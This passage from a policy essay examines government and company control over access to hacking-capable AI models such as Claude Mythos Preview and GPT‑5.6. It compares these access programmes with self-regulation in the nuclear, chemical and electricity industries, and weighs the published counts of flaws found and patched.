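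The comparison with other dual-use technology supports the review but not keeping its rules secret. For decades, the US government has published the thresholds in its export rules, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a computer chip, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. Companies could therefore check whether the rules applied to their products. Officials have a good reason to hide the test questions, since a developer that knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold. That does not justify hiding which kinds of ability count, how long a review can last or how a company can challenge the result.

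### De Mooy's five questions

De Mooy proposes that a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer five questions about any government review. The table applies them to the order's text and to events since June.

| Question | Executive Order 14409 | What has happened | What De Mooy proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What makes a model covered?** | Hacking ability above a threshold that officials set through classified tests; the NSA's director decides | The threshold is not public; open-source models are reportedly exempt | Publish the kinds of ability that count and the standard of evidence |
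| **How long can review last?** | Up to 30 days before release to partners; no rule for what happens afterwards | The limited preview of GPT‑5.6 lasted about two weeks; the export controls, which were separate, lasted 19 days | A maximum period, then release by default unless the government invokes a specific legal power |
| **Who gets access?** | The developer and the government choose partners together; no criteria beyond the general aims | Roughly 100 organisations had access in early August; the criteria are not public | Publish the criteria for eligibility |
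| **Can a developer appeal?** | No procedure, and no enforceable rights | The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic, but there was no defined way to seek this | Written reasons and an appeal to a different authority |
| **What does the public learn?** | No duty to publish anything | The framework was still secret in mid-October | Yearly statistics, reports to Congress and prompt notice of any restriction |

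Almost none of these questions has a clear answer under the process. The 30-day limit is the closest thing to a rule, but De Mooy notes that the order does not define when the period starts, when officials may extend it, or what happens when it ends. Under her proposal, a review could end in only a few ways, such as release, release with conditions, limited deployment, or a delay of fixed length. For GPT‑5.6, officials would have had to choose limited deployment, explain in writing what danger justified it, and state when it would end.

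Her third question matters most for access programmes. She calls the list of approved organisations "industrial policy without accountability" and expects researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups to be shut out because they lack the standing to negotiate. Anthropic has now disclosed more about its criteria, on its help page for applicants, than the government has about its own.

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal article, based on unnamed sources, saying that administration officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June to pause its public reports on the models it had tested while they implemented Executive Order 14409. If the Journal is right, a hospital that wanted to compare dangerous models had less independent evidence, even though the order gave the government more information about them.

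Both De Mooy and Conner would keep some government power. Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. This would address the defenders' main point, since the government could still act quickly in an emergency. The government would then have to justify the restriction, and the company could challenge it.

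### Does government involvement refute the charge of capture?

The events of June are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI companies control American policy, because the government shut down one leading developer's best models for nineteen days and delayed another's launch. The order told officials to design the framework with developers, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before the 4 August meeting, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. If the industry were regulating itself, it would normally have written the framework.

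The order Trump signed was still partly favourable to the companies, because it made the review voluntary and gave officials a third of the time the May draft would have allowed. Some in the industry had asked for an even shorter period, so the result looks like a compromise, but we don't know how much their lobbying contributed to it.

There is also some evidence that companies accepted voluntary testing partly to avoid stricter rules. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that AI companies were cooperating with the White House on testing "to avoid more draconian steps". This would support the critics' fourth premise if a stricter rule had a real chance of adoption, but Axios relied on unnamed sources and did not identify such a rule. In July, the Congressional Research Service still presented compulsory testing as an option for Congress, so the order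 had not ended discussion of it.

The government's involvement therefore shows that developers don't always decide alone who gets access. The charge of regulatory capture is weakest for the models that worry the government most, but the argument isn't wholly refuted, because most users of Daybreak and of Anthropic's lower tiers still depend on the developer's decision.

### From company discretion to executive discretion

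Involving officials in the decision may not help an applicant who is refused, because Executive Order 14409 brings in a public body but provides no appeal. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes this as a "quiet relocation" of the question of access out of open politics.

Conner worries most that a president could use this discretion against opponents. He imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not its Democratic counterpart, or holding back one company's model while letting through one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. He offers no evidence that either has happened. But with a secret list and no published criteria, outsiders would struggle to detect such favouritism.

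He can point to a real conflict that could have affected a decision. The administration had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February over the military's use of its models, and the Pentagon was trying to designate the company a "supply chain risk". When the Commerce Department then restricted only Anthropic's models, it was natural to suspect retaliation. But Amazon had reported a specific security problem, and two weeks later the government also asked OpenAI, with which it had no comparable dispute, to limit a launch. Both facts count against retaliation. The restriction on OpenAI was much milder, but GPT‑5.6 was not yet on sale, so officials could limit access without cutting off existing users.

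In principle, the government has a better claim than a company to make these choices. Voters can replace a president, Congress can investigate, and courts can review an agency's actions, while Anthropic answers mainly to its owners and customers. Secrecy weakens all three checks. Voters, for example, cannot judge a list they have not seen. A company that depends on officials for its next release also has reason not to sue them.

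This interpretation has the most evidence. The order's text, the unpublished framework and the nineteen-day shutdown all show officials exercising wide discretion with few public rules. The complaint about accountability is serious, but this is regulatory capture only if an industry directed how officials used that discretion.

### A new route for favoured firms

Government involvement could also give well-connected companies an advantage they could not get alone. The Commerce Department, unlike OpenAI, can forbid Anthropic to sell a model. A developer's large customers could lobby officials for a place on the list of trusted partners, while a small company would not know which officials to contact.

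Amazon's part in the shutdown shows how this might work. Amazon develops its own AI models, and information from its researchers led within a day to a government order against a competitor. But Amazon has also invested in Anthropic and sells Claude through its cloud service, so the shutdown probably hurt Amazon too. Reporting a serious flaw to the government can be responsible, and the published accounts don't show that Jassy asked for the models to be withdrawn. The case would be evidence of capture if Amazon had sought the restriction for its own benefit and officials had acted without checking the flaw themselves.

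OpenAI could benefit while Anthropic's best models were unavailable. Its gain was limited because its own new model, GPT‑5.6, was restricted until 8 July, about a week after the controls on Anthropic ended. If OpenAI had influenced the government to win Anthropic's customers, it would hardly have wanted GPT‑5.6 held back during the same weeks.

Smaller developers have a stronger complaint about the secret framework. Stan (2026) observes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that only the big companies have read it, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that critics warn the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. A large company that knows the framework can schedule its review in advance and tell customers when a model will be ready. A smaller company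 must decide whether to take part in a process it has not seen, and may lose customers to a competitor that can advertise a completed review.

The framework may have the opposite effect on open-source developers. If it exempts their models, they would avoid the 30-day review and could release faster than the large companies, but they would lose some influence over the rules. The exemption would make it harder to argue that the big developers designed the framework to keep out open-source competition.

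Some officials are aware of the risk of regulatory capture. Baker Botts report that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that work as a "moat" against competitors. David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic in 2025 of seeking such rules, called the company reckless on 13 June for how it released Fable 5, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026). Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that by the end of the month he was warning that limits on access to the best American models could weaken the country's position in the AI race. This public disagreement among officials and former officials about how far to restrict access does not suggest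 that a single company or group of investors was directing them.

The published evidence shows more clearly that favouritism is possible than that it has happened. If the government released the names of the roughly 100 organisations with access in August, along with when and why each gained it, the public could check whether political donors, investors in AI companies or existing customers did better than utilities and hospitals with an equal need.

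## Self-regulation in nuclear power, chemicals and electricity

Boeing and the makers of food ingredients misused the power to check themselves, but three American industries that run dangerous systems have tried self-regulation on a large scale with mixed results. Nuclear operators inspect one another's plants and seem to have made them safer. Chemical companies adopted codes of conduct that did not measurably cut pollution. Electricity companies relied on voluntary standards until a 2003 blackout cut power to about 50 million people, after which Congress made the standards binding.

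### Enforced self-regulation and the sanctions pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) propose enforced self-regulation as one alternative to choosing between strict state control and trusting business. Each company writes rules to suit its own operations, and a public agency approves and enforces them. The company also sets up its own inspection team, and government inspectors mainly check that the team is independent and tough. If managers overrule the team, its director must tell the agency, and failing to do so is a crime.

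The proposal draws on insiders' knowledge. Braithwaite studied the Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, where three inspectors from headquarters arrived unannounced twice a year and usually stayed for over a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew the date in advance. Company inspectors can also set traps. A quality manager at one drug company slipped weak samples into the laboratory's tests to see whether staff would report them, which a government inspector had no legal power to do. But managers can ignore a skilled team when following its advice is expensive, so Ayres and Braithwaite want the state to back the team.

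They also want agencies to have a range of penalties, which they picture as a pyramid. At the bottom, where most cases should end, the agency persuades. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes a fine, then prosecutes, then suspends the company's licence, and finally revokes it. A company that sees these steps ahead has reason to cooperate early. An agency that can only revoke licences is weaker than it looks, because companies can safely ignore the threat when carrying it out would be absurd, such as taking a television station off the air over a minor breach.

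A second pyramid applies to whole industries. The state starts by letting an industry regulate itself. If that goes badly, it moves to enforced self-regulation, and then to detailed government rules with less and less discretion over punishment. An industry association therefore has a reason to discipline its worst members before they bring stricter rules on everyone.

### A seat for public-interest groups

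Cooperation between a regulator and a company can turn into capture. In a study of 96 Australian agencies, Braithwaite and a colleague found that agencies prosecuted less when they dealt with few companies, sent the same inspectors each time, and hired many inspectors from the industry. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that these conditions help both sides trust each other but also make it easier to corrupt the inspector. Agencies often rotate inspectors to prevent corruption, but this also destroys the trust.

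Ayres and Braithwaite instead propose tripartism, which gives a public-interest group three rights:

- to see all the information the regulator has;
- to sit at the table when the regulator and the company negotiate;
- to sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator.

In a factory, the group could be a trade union. Its elected safety representative would accompany the inspector, attend the meeting at the end of the visit, and go to court if the inspector wrongly let the company off. Most Australian states had recently reformed workplace safety along these lines.

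A company might capture the public-interest group as well. To prevent this, Ayres and Braithwaite would let groups compete for the seat and members vote out representatives who became too friendly with the company. They also recognise that a group can do little with its rights if it can't afford experts, so the state may have to pay for the experts.

They describe their case for tripartism as purely theoretical. *Self-interest and responsive regulation* objects that they underestimate the subtle ways interest groups influence policy, and that their remedies are therefore unlikely to make regulation serve the public better. In *Responsive regulation*, a later summary of his work, Braithwaite still argues that money will capture and corrupt regulation unless a third party takes part. Evidence from the nuclear, chemical and electricity industries cannot settle this disagreement, because none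 of them gave an outside group all three rights.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The industry formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the advice of a panel set up by President Carter, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies. The team watches people at work, compares what it sees with INPO's standards, and grades the plant. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but the chief executives of the other operators learn them at a yearly meeting. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists numerical grades, tough language and pressure from the industry among the reasons it works.

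The other executives care about a bad grade because they could end up paying for an accident. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own liability insurance covers, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute, now over $100 million per reactor. Operators also insure their plants through a company they own together, and a poor grade can raise a plant's premium. Devanney, a nuclear power blogger, claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. A second serious accident might also have led the public to demand the closure of every plant. The title of Rees's detailed history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to this shared danger.

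INPO also has the backing of a public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses plants and can shut them down. In 1987 the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO had been criticising the plant's management for years with little effect. In early 1988, with the plant still closed, INPO sent the owner's directors a scathing assessment, and the company's two top executives soon left. Pressure from other operators succeeded only after the regulator had acted. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that INPO has twice given its own assessments to the NRC, one of which led to a shutdown.

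American nuclear plants became much more reliable. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and less than one a year two decades later. Rees credits self-regulation with a surprising success. Wolak and Taylor, who compare nuclear power with finance, count INPO's monitoring and incentives among the reasons the industry has managed risk relatively well.

It is hard to say how much of this improvement INPO caused. All the operators joined, so there are no comparable American plants outside the scheme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that this makes many such programmes difficult to evaluate. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and operators had a financial reason to keep their reactors running.

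The two layers of inspection did not catch everything either. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The damage had been growing for years without INPO or the NRC stopping it.

INPO's success may also tempt the industry to ask for weaker public oversight. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Why NRC Nuclear Safety Inspections are Necessary* (2017) reports that NRC staff wanted to reorganise engineering inspections to save 8 to 15% of the working hours. The industry proposed that plants assess themselves instead and mail in the results. If INPO works partly because operators fear the NRC, removing the NRC's inspectors could weaken INPO as well as the NRC.

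### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The whole chemical industry's reputation suffered, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care and made it compulsory for members. Its six codes contained over 100 practices, including some for preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies.

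The codes specified what companies had to do, but not what results they had to achieve. One code required "ongoing reduction" of waste, which, as King and Lenox point out, a company could satisfy by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

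King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government, so they could follow 3,606 chemical facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They first weighted each chemical by its danger, dividing the number of pounds released by the number of pounds that would require emergency action if spilled accidentally. That threshold is 1 pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so 10 pounds of arsenic count as much as 50,000 pounds of the alcohol.

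They then estimated how much a facility of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and measured how far each facility's emissions were above or below that level. This kept a factory from looking badly run just because it was large or in a dirty line of business. Finally, they compared the yearly improvement of members with that of non-members.

Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant in a stricter analysis, which relied on firms that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up improvement, but weaker evidence that the programme slowed it down. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half in the same period,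 so a member could truthfully report large reductions while non-members did better. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox thought public pressure and more efficient production explained most of the industry's progress.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticised this comparison because firms choose whether to join. If the companies that find it hardest to cut pollution join to get help, the programme will look worse than it is. To avoid this problem, they used pressures on a company's other plants. For example, if regulators force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining costs Dow less. Its Louisiana plant then enters the programme for reasons unrelated to conditions in Louisiana, which makes it a fairer test of the programme.

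This method made the programme look worse. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013) found that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants owned by non-members. Plants in the study reduced pollution by about 4% a year on average, so membership offset roughly four years of reductions.

But in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, the same researchers estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3% (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, put the figure at only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both estimates are favourable, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Companies may have more reason to prevent accidents than pollution, because an explosion destroys their own equipment and attracts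 reporters, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from steady pollution.

From 2005 the association required outside auditors to certify members, which seemed to answer the main criticism. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no detectable effect of certification on emissions in a study of 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either. An auditor who checks whether a company has the right procedures may approve a plant that pollutes as much as before.

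The industry also had a public advisory panel, but it had far fewer rights than Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. A former member recalls in Gadfly's *Environmental Ethics* that the association abolished the panel in 2000 and ended its successor in 2006. Some critics see Responsible Care as a publicity effort to head off regulation, much as the forestalling model predicts. The study of accidents suggests this is too harsh, since publicity alone would hardly have made plants safer.

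### Electricity before and after the 2003 blackout

Electricity companies share a grid, and when one power line fails, its current immediately shifts to other lines, which may then overload. After a blackout across the north-eastern United States and Ontario in 1965, the industry founded the council now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). It wrote standards for running the grid and relied on companies to follow them voluntarily.

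On 14 August 2003 an alarm system failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company that also owned Davis-Besse, and the operators did not realise for over an hour. During that time, three high-voltage lines shut down after touching trees that the company had let grow too tall. The remaining lines overloaded, and the failure spread across eight American states and Ontario. A joint American and Canadian task force estimated the cost to the United States at between $4 billion and $10 billion. It found several violations of NERC's standards, but NERC had no power to fine anyone for them.

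Trees had also contributed to two large blackouts in the western United States in 1996, so the industry had ample warning. Every company wants a reliable grid, but each pays the full cost of trimming its own trees and shares the benefit with everyone else. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, identifies this free riding as one of the main obstacles to self-regulation.

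NERC had recognised the problem and had been asking Congress for binding standards since the late 1990s. Wider disputes over energy policy delayed the proposal, and Congress passed it only in 2005. A self-regulating industry may therefore want a law, although the delay in passing this one did harm.

Under the 2005 law, the industry still drafts the standards through NERC. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them or sends them back. It can also order NERC to write a standard on a particular danger, but it cannot write the text itself. When the first 83 standards became binding in June 2007, a company that broke one risked a fine of up to $1 million a day. The maximum has since risen with inflation. This arrangement is close to enforced self-regulation, except that one set of rules covers the whole industry.

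The United States has not had another blackout as large as the one in 2003, but such events are rare, so this is weak evidence of the law's effect. In September 2011 a line failure in Arizona still led to a blackout for about 2.7 million customers across the south-west.

Letting the industry draft standards can also be slow. After a freeze disabled power plants in Texas in February 2011, staff from FERC and NERC recommended better protection against cold. NERC issued voluntary guidance instead of a binding standard. In February 2021 a worse freeze disabled many more plants, over 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, and more than 200 people died. The first binding standards for cold weather took effect in 2023.

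### Conditions for effective self-regulation

The table separates electricity before and after the law, because the industry stayed much the same while the rules changed.

| | Nuclear power | Chemicals before 2005 | Electricity under voluntary standards | Electricity since 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outside inspection** | Teams with staff from other operators; also the NRC | None required; companies assessed themselves | Reviews by industry councils | Audits by NERC and its regional bodies |
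| **Sanctions** | Embarrassment among peers; higher insurance costs; closure by the NRC | Expulsion, which the association had not used | Peer pressure | Large fines |
| **Public authority behind the scheme** | The NRC | None that enforced the codes | None that enforced the standards | FERC |
| **Shared loss if one member fails** | High: shared insurance and a threat to every plant | Mostly damage to reputation | High: failures spread through the grid | High, for the same reason |
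| **Published results** | INPO's grades are secret; the NRC publishes its own findings | Toxic releases, because the law required it | Reports on major blackouts | Penalties, though often without the company's name in cybersecurity cases |

The best-supported condition for effective self-regulation is a public authority that can punish failure. Nuclear power had one from the start, electricity companies got one only after voluntary standards had failed, and Responsible Care never had one. Andrew King reached a similar conclusion in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, listing pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation among the things that make such programmes effective. When a White House commission considered a version of INPO for offshore drilling after the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, its co-chairman Bill Reilly said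 that it would have to supplement strong federal regulation.

Shared losses help self-regulation work, but they are not enough. Electricity companies depended on one another as much as nuclear operators did, yet FirstEnergy still failed to trim the trees near its power lines. The nuclear industry also exposed each operator to a possible bill for the shared danger, and gave executives a regular occasion to confront the worst performers.

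Inspection seems to work when competent people examine how a company actually performs. INPO's teams watch operators at work, while certifying chemical companies had no detectable effect. So having an outside inspector is not enough, and what the inspector examines matters at least as much.

INPO's record also shows that an industry can regulate itself well without publishing its grades. Secrecy may even encourage staff to admit mistakes. But the NRC can inspect the same plants. Responsible Care had no such regulator, and researchers discovered its poor results only because federal law made companies publish their emissions. Publication therefore matters most when no public authority can see the evidence.

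Three industries are too few to prove any of these conclusions. King and Lenox note that nuclear power had fewer companies than the chemical industry and less competition between them, which may explain part of INPO's success. Accidents and large blackouts are also so rare that a badly run industry can look safe for years. The case for a public authority is somewhat stronger than the others, because the electricity industry has operated both without one and with one, and its own council asked for the change.

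Access programmes for AI models meet these conditions only in part. The Commerce Department can punish a developer severely, as it did when it forced Anthropic's best models offline in June 2026, but there are few milder penalties apart from fines for breaking a safety framework. US officials help review applicants for Anthropic's highest tier, but no outside body regularly inspects how Anthropic or OpenAI choose the rest of their users. A disastrous attack could lead to strict laws for every developer, but developers do not insure one another, and a competitor might win customers from the company at fault. Neither company publishes how many applicants it refuses. In these respects, the programmes resemble early Responsible Care more than INPO. Tripartism would give a group such as an association of hospitals or water utilities the right to see refusal records, help set the criteria, and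 challenge decisions in court.

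## Whether voluntary access programmes set useful norms

A norm here is a practice that companies come to expect of one another, whether or not a law requires it. Voluntary schemes in other industries worked best when a public authority backed them, and access programmes began without that backing. Defenders of the access programmes can still argue that they protected important software when no government was ready to, and that they gave lawmakers practices to copy.

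### Acting before governments were ready

In April 2026 no public body had a procedure for deciding who should get a model like Claude Mythos Preview. Executive Order 14409 came eight weeks after the launch of Project Glasswing, and officials did not finish its framework until August. Anthropic said at the launch that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. If these partners had waited for a government procedure, they would have got access at least four months later.

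Governments can move quickly when they already have the power to act. The Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after Fable 5's release. But export controls only let officials forbid access, so the department could not have used them to give Mythos Preview to the maintainers of the Linux kernel. The need for speed is therefore a better argument for letting a company share the model with defenders than for letting it decide whom to refuse.

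Officials can also slow a voluntary programme. *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* (2026), a newsletter commentary, relays a Wall Street Journal report of 30 April that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand Glasswing from about 50 organisations to about 120. The White House reportedly feared misuse and a shortage of computing power for the government's own work. Anthropic added about 150 organisations on 2 June, but it is unclear whether the company would have done so sooner without the opposition.

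Just Security accepts that Anthropic's choices appear reasonable but objects that the next company's might not be. Another developer could release a similar model to everyone. It could also publish the model's weights, after which nobody could withdraw it.

A week after Glasswing, OpenAI also limited GPT‑5.4‑Cyber to vetted users, but on 24 April the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of V4-Pro for anyone to download. V4-Pro was probably less dangerous than Mythos Preview, though according to the newsletter nobody had yet published a direct comparison of their hacking abilities. Anthropic's programme could not have stopped DeepSeek from releasing a more dangerous model. The lack of a public procedure justified acting in April, but is a poor reason to leave later decisions to whichever company builds the next model.

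### Counting the flaws

Most figures on the programmes' results come from Anthropic, which has a reason to present Glasswing as a success. The October figures in CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* come from Anthropic's survey of some of its partners. Anthropic (2026) also keeps a public dashboard of its reports to open-source projects. Its figures for May appear in *Project Glasswing: AI Discovery Outpaces Open Source Patching Capacity* (2026) by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

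Outsiders provide some checks. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, counts the severe flaws that 21 large software makers and projects publish each month. VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, compares Anthropic's claims with the ledger in which Anthropic gradually reveals its open-source findings, and published its latest count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

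In the table, "severe" means that someone rated the flaw high or critical.

| Period in 2026 | Result | Source | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **To 22 May** | Over 10,000 severe flaws in partners' software | Anthropic | Partners' own counts, mostly without details |
| **To 22 May** | 97 of 1,596 open-source reports patched | Cloud Security Alliance | Many reports were recent |
| **April to July** | At least 129,000 verified flaws in partners' systems | CNA | Survey of a limited number of partners |
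| **July** | About 2,500 severe flaws published, five times the monthly record before Mythos Preview | Epoch AI | Does not isolate the effect of access programmes |
| **To 2 November** | 629 of 5,087 open-source reports patched | Anthropic | Only patches that Anthropic knows of |
| **To 2 November** | 217 flaws marked fixed in the public ledger | VulnCheck | The ledger may omit some repairs |

Results from named organisations are easier to believe than Anthropic's totals, because those organisations could dispute a false figure. Anthropic reported in May that the internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them severe. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

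Anthropic expects the true number of flaws to be at least five times the survey's figure. That may be right, but partners with the most to report may also have been the most willing to answer. 129,000 flaws could also include many that hardly matter. By October, more than 33,000 of the flaws that partners and Anthropic had found were rated severe.

Claude seems to overrate severity, at least in open-source software. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares Claude's ratings with those of the software's maintainers for the same findings. Claude rated 91.5% of them severe, and the maintainers only 51.3%. As of May, mostly independent reviewers had checked some of the findings that Mythos Preview rated severe and had confirmed that rating for 62.4% of them. Any total of severe findings that relies on Claude's ratings is probably much too high.

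Epoch AI's figures are the best independent sign that disclosures of severe flaws rose after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The 21 organisations in its count, which include most of Glasswing's launch partners, had never published more than about 490 in a month before the announcement. They published around 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. Epoch AI cautions that people may also have been looking harder, and the count includes flaws found with other tools. But Mosk's comparison with Chinese firms, in which organisations with access more than doubled their disclosures, also suggests that access helped.

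### Repairs and the burden on maintainers

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a patch and users install it. Anthropic said in May that maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 severe open-source flaws it had reported. It said that many reports were recent, that it had probably missed some patches, and that maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked it to slow down.

By November, maintainers had patched about 12% of all the flaws reported to them, up from 6% in May, but the first explanation no longer applies to the reports Anthropic sent in the spring.

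VulnCheck compares its 217 fixes with all 37,966 of Anthropic's findings, which makes the record look worse than it is. Most of those findings were unconfirmed, and Anthropic had reported only about 5,000 to the maintainers who would have to fix them. Counting only reported flaws is fairer, but the record still looks poor because nearly nine in ten of them had no known patch.

It is less clear why Anthropic's dashboard shows 629 patches and its ledger only 217. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that the dashboard counts any patch that arrives after a report. The ledger reveals findings later, so it may omit some patches. But Garrity found in September that one of Anthropic's public lists contained 70 CVEs (entries in the main public catalogue of known flaws) and another contained 82, which looks more like poor record-keeping than a delay.

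The security expert Bruce Schneier had already complained about the lack of detail in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He wrote that almost none of the flaws had been patched, that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but publishing how many flaws each group of partners found and repaired would not help attackers. Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, but he offered no test results. The published tests show that Mythos was at least better at exploiting them.

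On 8 October, Anthropic said it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws in open-source software but had manually reviewed only about 6,000 (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). It launched OSS Scanner, a service that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. The service removes a bottleneck at Anthropic by giving more work to maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

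Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor, and nine still needed a decision. Curl has had unusually close scrutiny, so other projects may get more useful reports, but maintainers still have to spend time checking false ones.

Repairs go faster when a company fixes its own code. In three weeks, customers using Claude Security with Claude Opus 4.7, a model that was already generally available, patched over 2,100 flaws. This count covers all severities, so we can't compare it directly with the open-source figures, but it suggests that much of the benefit comes from having staff to make repairs and does not require access to a restricted model.

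### Whether attacks became rarer

VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 CVEs and reports that attackers exploited only two of them, which it takes as evidence that Anthropic overstated the danger. But a programme that finds flaws before attackers do should also produce few exploited flaws, so the low number is equally consistent with the programme working. The total of 442 also excludes flaws that partners fixed without crediting Anthropic.

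Attacks in general did not surge in the first half of 2026. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that attackers exploited roughly 200 CVEs within a month of publication, in line with the two previous years. Recorded Future (2026), a threat intelligence company, found that most attacks involving AI in that period added AI to existing methods and were not fully autonomous. Restricting Mythos Preview may have helped, or the danger may have been smaller than Anthropic feared. Garrity, a persistent critic of Glasswing, still thinks that giving defenders better models is more likely to help them than to help attackers.

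Anthropic acknowledged in May that finding flaws rapidly and patching them slowly "presents new risks". The Cloud Security Alliance points out that industrial control systems and medical devices may take months or years to update. But its report's claim that attackers exploit 28.3% of CVEs within a day of publication is overstated. By Garrity's count, the number of newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 was only 1.4% of the number of CVEs published.

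### Practices that OpenAI and Anthropic share

The programmes have grown more alike since February, and the table shows which of their practices appear in official rules.

| Practice | OpenAI | Anthropic | Law or official standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Identity checks** | Pilot in February | Cyber Verification Program, running by May | Not required by the frontier AI laws |
| **Early access for chosen defenders** | GPT‑5.4‑Cyber in April | Glasswing, a week earlier | Executive Order 14409, as a voluntary process |
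| **Tiers with fewer refusals** | In use by April | Three tiers from October | Not required by the frontier AI laws |
| **Monitoring and data retention** | Automated monitoring from February; retention rules under Daybreak | Retention required in October, with exemptions | Monitoring is an example of a safety measure in the EU code |

The order of events suggests that Anthropic learned from OpenAI's identity checks and that OpenAI learned from Anthropic's restricted launch. They may also have reached similar solutions independently, because both had to separate defenders from attackers who make the same requests. In April, Anthropic invited other AI companies to help set standards for the industry. By June, it wanted Glasswing to push institutions towards "operating norms" suited to cheap models with strong hacking skills.

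Customers' wishes can change a shared practice such as data retention. Developers need records of use to detect misuse, but banks and hospitals may not want an AI company to hold their data. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic planned to let eligible companies keep the data in cloud systems they control, and that some organisations could use the programme without any data retention until then. These exceptions may be sensible, but they make it harder for Anthropic to notice misuse by the customers that receive them.

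Nine months before Glasswing, the EU's code of practice listed limiting a model to vetted users and gradually widening access as an example of a safety measure. Glasswing applied that idea on a large scale. Executive Order 14409 then involved the government in choosing early partners, which is the closest any official text has come to adopting the programmes' approach. The order did not adopt the programmes' published criteria, and no frontier AI law requires a developer to explain why it refused someone access.

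### How company safety policies became law

Company safety policies are a better example of a voluntary practice that became law. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, setting out dangerous abilities to test for and the safeguards the company would need before going further. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework that December, and sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish similar policies. The EU's code of practice and California's SB 53 turned the idea into official rules in 2025.

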